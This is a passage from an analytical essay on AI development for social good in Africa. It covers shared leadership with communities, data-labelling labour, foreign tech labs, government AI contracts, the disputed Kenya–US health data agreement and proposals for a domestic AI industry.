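Some organisations avoid the partnership problem by employing their own developers. Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight deployed systems. In two of them, FarmerChat and PROMPTS, the organisation that ran the service also built the AI. FarmerChat advises about 15,000 farmers in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and India. PROMPTS answers text messages from about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Because existing models handled languages such as Hausa badly, the PROMPTS team further trained its own language model, and field partners helped label the examples. PROMPTS sends medical questions to human experts. The service started only after the team signed agreements with county governments, and it carries the county's name so that mothers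 will trust it.

These cases show that such organisations can build AI at scale, but not that in-house development is necessary. The other six systems were partnerships in which a non-profit handled the fieldwork and a technology company did the engineering. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues also chose only projects that were already in use, so readers cannot tell from their study how many similar ones failed. Building in-house gives control to an organisation that works with farmers or mothers, rather than to the farmers or mothers themselves.

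African organisations can take foreign money and still direct their own projects. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed its own study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, trained and tested the models, and released them openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing, about 20 hours on high-end processors, but the foundation had no authority over the design. The project was small, and funders may find it harder to leave such decisions to others when the project is a national health service. Larger donors are now funding African-language technology too. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft are backing work with Masakhane, a grassroots network in the field.

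### Who pays, and who speaks?

Shared leadership takes a lot of time, work and money. Building trust can take months or even years, according to *Funding AI for Good*, and that is long enough to use up a typical grant. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) reports that working from the bottom up took "an immense amount of labour" in a community-led project to collect data about food around the world. Unless someone pays for it, much of that labour falls on staff who already have full-time jobs. Delay also harms the people who are waiting. A PROMPTS developer said that a year spent waiting for better commercial models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. A year of preliminary meetings might have had the same effect.

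The first conversation, at least, can take little effort. A researcher told Majumdar and colleagues about a single visit to a conservation organisation, where a senior official loved the idea of using AI but the rangers did not. The rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers had better guns than they did.

It also showed how hard it is to say who speaks for a community. If the researchers had signed a co-leadership agreement with the official, they could have said they had consulted their partner, and the rangers would have got software. *Come to us first* has a similar gap, since it interviewed people from organisations that serve refugees and farmers but not the refugees and farmers themselves. Its authors acknowledge this and plan to study them later. Okolo and Lin distinguish direct users, such as officials who use an AI system to help decide on aid, from indirect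 users, such as the citizens who do or don't receive it. A constitution agreed only with the officials would exclude the people with most to lose. Including the citizens would be fairer but would make consensus harder, because a rule that sends aid to one village may take it from another.

Participation-washing means treating a project as legitimate merely because some affected people took part. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warned against it and divided participation into work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People whose data trains a model without their consent or payment are doing work. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which the community helps decide how to build the model, and whether to build it at all. Companies have long found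 the weaker kinds useful. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American corporations adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost, and the workers who helped did not have to benefit.

A reasonable test of shared leadership is whether the community organisation could have changed the project's goal or stopped it. The three-month grant fails this test, even though the organisation applied for it, supplied the ideas and helped with the publication. Eight developers involved stakeholders in choosing problems, but for most of them we can't tell whether the test is met, because stakeholders can be involved without making the final decision. Funders could find out by asking community organisations what they had turned down, but they would need someone independent to ask, because some interviewees in *Come to us first* felt obliged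 to praise their technology partners' expertise to get funding.

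## Data extraction and dependence on foreign firms

Data extraction means taking data or data work from a population while the benefits and control go elsewhere. It can happen even when local people share the lead on a project. For example, farmers may help design a chatbot, record the speech that trains it and correct its answers, while a foreign company owns the model and charges the farmers' government to use it.

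In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), Chan, Okolo and two colleagues, all working at North American institutions, argued that the AI industry can include many more people from the Global South without changing who holds power and profits. Technology companies were then hiring workers and opening laboratories in poorer countries. The four welcomed some of this but thought it gave people there too little chance to lead.

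### Labellers and laboratories

Data labelling is the paid work of tagging images, text or sound so that a model can learn from them. A labeller may spend the day drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs to train a self-driving car. Workers at Samasource, an American company that hired labellers in Africa, earned about $8 a day, according to a 2018 BBC report that Chan and colleagues cite. The company "made $19 million in 2019."

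The authors call this a "massive profit disparity," while accepting that $8 may be a living wage in some places. The two numbers do not show how large the disparity was, because that also depends on how many people Samasource employed. If the $19 million was revenue, the company had to pay wages out of it, and it would cover 9,500 people at $8 a day for 250 days. The wage figure is also eight years old, so it is weak evidence of what a labeller earns today.

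Chan and colleagues make a stronger case against the job itself. Labellers learn few technical skills, have no route to promotion, and often do not know what their labels are for. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the client sets the price and can reject finished work. Workers are anonymous, so they have little chance to build relationships with clients that might lead to training or better pay. Chan and colleagues compare this to colonial economies, in which Africans supplied labour and raw materials while Europeans kept banking, insurance and trade for themselves. The comparison fits the division of labour better than the coercion, since a labeller in Nairobi can turn the job down, though they may have no better option.

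Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 Georgetown University report on 62 AI labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Although 68 percent of the labs were outside the United States, 68 percent of the staff worked inside it. Only four labs were in Africa. They concluded that the foreign labs had, on average, half as many staff as the American ones, but the figures imply a larger gap. If about 42 foreign labs shared 32 percent of the staff and 20 American labs shared the other 68 percent, the average foreign lab had less than a quarter as many people as the average American one.

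African labs also tended to recruit their leaders from elsewhere. The head of Google's lab in Accra, originally from Senegal, came from Facebook in California, and Microsoft's director in Nairobi came from the company's lab in India. A new lab may need experienced outsiders, but if the managers always come from outside, local staff do not get to decide what the lab works on.

Masakhane, the African-language research network, is an example of the intended alternative. Its members told potential partners that they were researchers, "not just annotators or translators". They offered to connect people with annotators, but would not support projects that treated Africans only as data sources or consumers. A company that works with Masakhane on those terms has to share the research as well as the labelling.

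### Okolo's warnings to governments

Five years later, Okolo was more worried about the contracts governments sign. In *Multilateralism*, an interview for the AI Now Institute before the February 2026 AI summit in India, Okolo (2026) warned that companies may slip in clauses that give them sensitive data, or data on how people use a service. Officials without technical expertise may not notice. She said the companies want new customers and also data that would make their models fit more cultures.

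She also objected to companies helping to write the policies that will govern them. She cited Meta, which she said had helped draft national AI strategies in countries such as Nigeria. She accused such companies of pressing governments to weaken data privacy rules. Okolo worked on the Nigerian strategy herself and may have seen this first-hand, but she did not say which passages Meta had influenced. Consulting a company is also reasonable if officials can recognise self-serving advice and reject it.

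Her third warning was that a supplier may offer a government low prices for the first couple of years, until use grows and the government can no longer afford the system. The government would then have spent money on a tool it has to abandon.

### The Kenya–United States health agreement

Okolo's example of a bad data clause came from a health partnership that she said would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data "for decades." The partnership is between two governments, so it is not direct evidence about company contracts, but its terms are public and Kenyans have disputed them in court.

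Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health framework on 4 December 2025, after the United States dismantled USAID, its main aid agency. Onukwue (2025), in *Kenya court suspends US health deal*, put the framework's value at $2.5 billion, with up to $1.6 billion from the United States. In the two governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025), the American contribution includes $175 million for health data systems. The plans include using AI to conduct disease surveillance, advise clinicians and forecast medical supplies. The framework left the terms of data sharing to a separate agreement.

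People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025) quotes that second agreement, which the newspaper dates to 8 December. It lasts seven years, two more than the framework. Kenya keeps ownership of the data and must limit the release of information that identifies individuals. The United States may use the data only for activities in the framework and must report any breach. Publications need Kenyan co-authors, and the two sides would have to negotiate separately over any benefits from the data.

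Okolo's "decades" therefore appears to be wrong for the agreement Kenya signed. The longer term probably comes from an American template. Jerving's (2025) *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reported that the template called for 25 years of data from disease specimens, and that Ouma Oluga, a senior Kenyan health official, said his government had refused to negotiate a specimen-sharing agreement. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* also described a 25-year provision, so Okolo was not alone in the confusion.

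Lawyers have disagreed about how well the terms protect Kenyans. In *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) found an express ban on using the data for other purposes, but could not see how Kenya would check that the United States obeyed it. They described this as ownership without control. In *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, Munga and Mosero (2026) found no binding limit on reuse in the framework and thought the data agreement too vague to enforce. They warned that the terms could let someone train AI models on the data without guaranteeing Kenya a share of the proceeds, but did not report that anyone had done so.

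Both governments stress that Kenya will share only aggregated data, meaning totals for groups of patients, but these totals can still reveal individuals. If a village clinic reports one HIV patient over the age of 70, a neighbour may be able to guess who it is. Someone with access to other datasets could make such matches on a large scale, and AI makes this easier. In JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), the legal scholar Shirley Genga credited the agreement with putting Kenyan law first, but criticised it for ignoring this use of AI.

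Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya challenged the framework in court over its privacy risks and the lack of public participation and parliamentary approval. The High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions on 11 December 2025 and the whole framework eight days later. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026, and the two governments launched the programme in June. In October, the appeal judges gave their reasons, holding that a continued suspension put the lives of patients with HIV, tuberculosis and malaria at risk, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). They did not decide whether the framework was constitutional. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reported that that case was still going on when the American envoy defended the agreement in late November.

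Okolo argued that governments may not understand what they sign. Kenya's refusal over specimens suggests that its officials understood a lot, and the court's reasoning suggests that the problem was instead that the country could not easily refuse. Uganda was even less able to refuse. Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026), in *Digital Colonialism*, reported that it gave the United States seven years of direct access to nine health data systems in a deal worth $1.7 billion in aid. "If you don't take it, you're going to die," the Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa told them.

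Better lawyers would not remove that pressure, although some governments have resisted it. Zimbabwe rejected its deal over data sharing, according to Munga and Mosero, and Senegal's agreement, according to its announcement, gave the United States no access to private patient data. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that Zambia, whose draft tied health aid to a separate deal on minerals, had not signed as of June. A government buying software from a company is usually in a stronger position than these three were, because it can switch suppliers without losing its HIV drugs.

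### When the discount ends

Okolo gave no figures for her warning about prices, but a hypothetical contract illustrates it. Suppose a supplier charges $1 a year for each user, with an 80 percent discount for the first two years. The service starts with one million users, and the number doubles every year. The government pays $0.2 million in the first year and $0.4 million in the second. A minister who budgeted from those two bills would expect to pay $0.8 million in the third year, but the bill is $4 million because the number of users has doubled and the price per user has risen from $0.20 to $1.

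Under the Cooperation Framework, Kenya plans to run its hospital information system in 2,000 facilities by 2026, 4,000 by 2027 and 8,000 by 2028, a realistic doubling each year. It also intends to pay the software licensing, cloud computing and hardware costs that the United States does not cover.

But the example assumes that the full price stays at $1, while AI has been getting cheaper quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Suppose a rival supplier offers the same service with no discount and passes on all of that saving.

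| Hypothetical year | Users | Bill under the contract | Bill from the rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 million | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | $400,000 | about $154,000 |
| 3 | 4 million | $4,000,000 | about $24,000 |

By the second year the discount is already a bad deal, and the danger then depends on whether the government can switch suppliers. A five-year contract, or a supplier that holds the only usable copy of the records, could cost the country far more than losing the discount.

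The rival's prices are the best case. A public service also needs staff, training and technical support, which do not become 13 times cheaper each year. If the model accounts for only half of the original dollar, the rival's bill in the third year is about $2 million. The bill could be higher if the government wants a newer, more expensive model or people use the service more often.

Some systems are easier to move to a new supplier than others. Penda Health could give its Kenyan instructions to a different model, though it would have to repeat its safety tests. If a supplier has retrained its own model on a ministry's records, the ministry may have to start again with another supplier.

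Okolo wants governments to employ analysts or researchers to work out long-term costs before signing contracts. An analyst could do the sums above in a few minutes, and would be more useful for checking the terms for ending a contract. She also wants governments in the Global South to share their experience. A ministry considering a national language model sponsored by OpenAI, for example, could ask another country whether its own had improved social services, or whether a small model had done as well. Such exchanges would cost little, but officials would have to be candid about their failures, and suppliers would have to let them discuss prices.

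### Data law and data workers

Okolo regards data-protection law as a foundation for regulating AI. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (2024) presents her fullest plan, the RICE framework (reformation, integration, cooperation and enforcement). Governments would update their data laws and the rules for sectors such as health and farming, then work with civil society and universities to publicize the new rules. Regional blocs would help countries that lack the staff to draft a law alone, and regulators would enforce the rules more strictly.

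The number of laws has grown since. Okolo counted 38 African Union members with data-protection laws in 2024, and Genga counted 44 African countries at the end of 2025, 38 of them with a working regulator. Enforcement is harder to judge. Okolo reported that Kenya's regulator fined four companies a total of more than 14 million shillings in 2023, and that South Africa's regulator fined the country's justice department. But offenders often ignored regulators' notices, and there was little information on whether they paid their fines. In Nigeria, illicit websites were selling people's national identity data for 100 naira, about six US cents.

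In 2025 a Kenyan court found that Worldcoin, a venture linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, had broken the Data Protection Act. The court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected from about 300,000 Kenyans, as Munga and Mosero recount. The ruling suggests that a good statute can restrain a powerful foreign company, at least when somebody brings a case. The same law helped opponents of the health agreement get a hearing.

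Data law mainly protects the people the data describes, so it does little for those who label it. In a commentary for Brookings (2024), Okolo proposed adding labour protections for data workers. Kenyan data workers have sued Facebook over working conditions and dismissals, and content moderators have formed unions in Kenya and Nigeria. Chan and colleagues also wanted better pay and conditions for labellers, and education that would let them move into building models.

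Labelling is easy to move, however. If Kenya alone raises the cost of the work, a client may send it to another country. That is a good reason to extend Okolo's regional approach beyond privacy to wages and working conditions, though a client could still leave the region.

### Building a domestic industry

The most ambitious remedy in the 2021 paper is an AI version of import substitution industrialisation, in which a country tries to make for itself what it has been buying abroad. The government protects chosen "infant industries" from foreign competition, subsidises them and invests in education and infrastructure. It withdraws the support once the firms can compete abroad.

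Chan and colleagues offer South Korea as a precedent. Its income per person was far below that of the United States in the 1960s but had caught up considerably by 2000. They cite work that links this success to import substitution, and name Samsung and the steelmaker POSCO as products of that policy. For AI, they propose public investment in training and infrastructure, money for domestic developers, and limits on how much foreign companies can participate in the domestic market or profit from it. They argue that the support should go to research and to building and deploying models, because labelling has low productivity. Countries would still have to work with foreign companies to learn from them.

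According to the paper, such a policy fails unless a country has enough agricultural input and skilled people, manages its foreign reserves carefully, and has a government that can coordinate with private firms. Without these, the country can even lose industry it already had.

The last condition is a problem for Okolo's argument. A ministry without the staff to judge a foreign company's product, a shortage she has described herself, will also struggle to tell which domestic firm deserves a subsidy, or when to stop paying it. South Korea is also a difficult model to copy. Many economists credit much of its rise to exports, because selling abroad forced its protected firms to match foreign competitors, a pressure that a developer doesn't face if its only customer is its own government.

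Limits on foreign companies would also do immediate harm. Penda's assistant runs on an American model, so a rule that kept such models out would take a useful tool away from Kenyan clinicians years before a domestic one could replace it. Training and subsidies for local developers carry less of this risk. Those developers could start by adapting existing models, as the PROMPTS team did, instead of building a leading one from scratch.

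Chan and colleagues acknowledge that foreign investment can help build those skills. They criticise companies for favouring places that already have strong universities and start-ups, but call Google's investment in infrastructure, training and start-ups in Ghana a "notable exception." They write that long-term investment of this kind can be a stepping stone for people the industry has left out. They give no results for Ghana, such as how many trainees found research jobs or how many start-ups survived.

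The Kenyan health framework offers a similar opportunity. Although it worries privacy lawyers, it also commits the two governments to moving American-run health data systems to Kenya's Digital Health Agency. If the agency can then run the systems and choose its own suppliers, Kenya will depend less on foreigners than it did before the deal. But if only the original contractors understand the systems, the agency will mostly have taken on the responsibility of paying for them.
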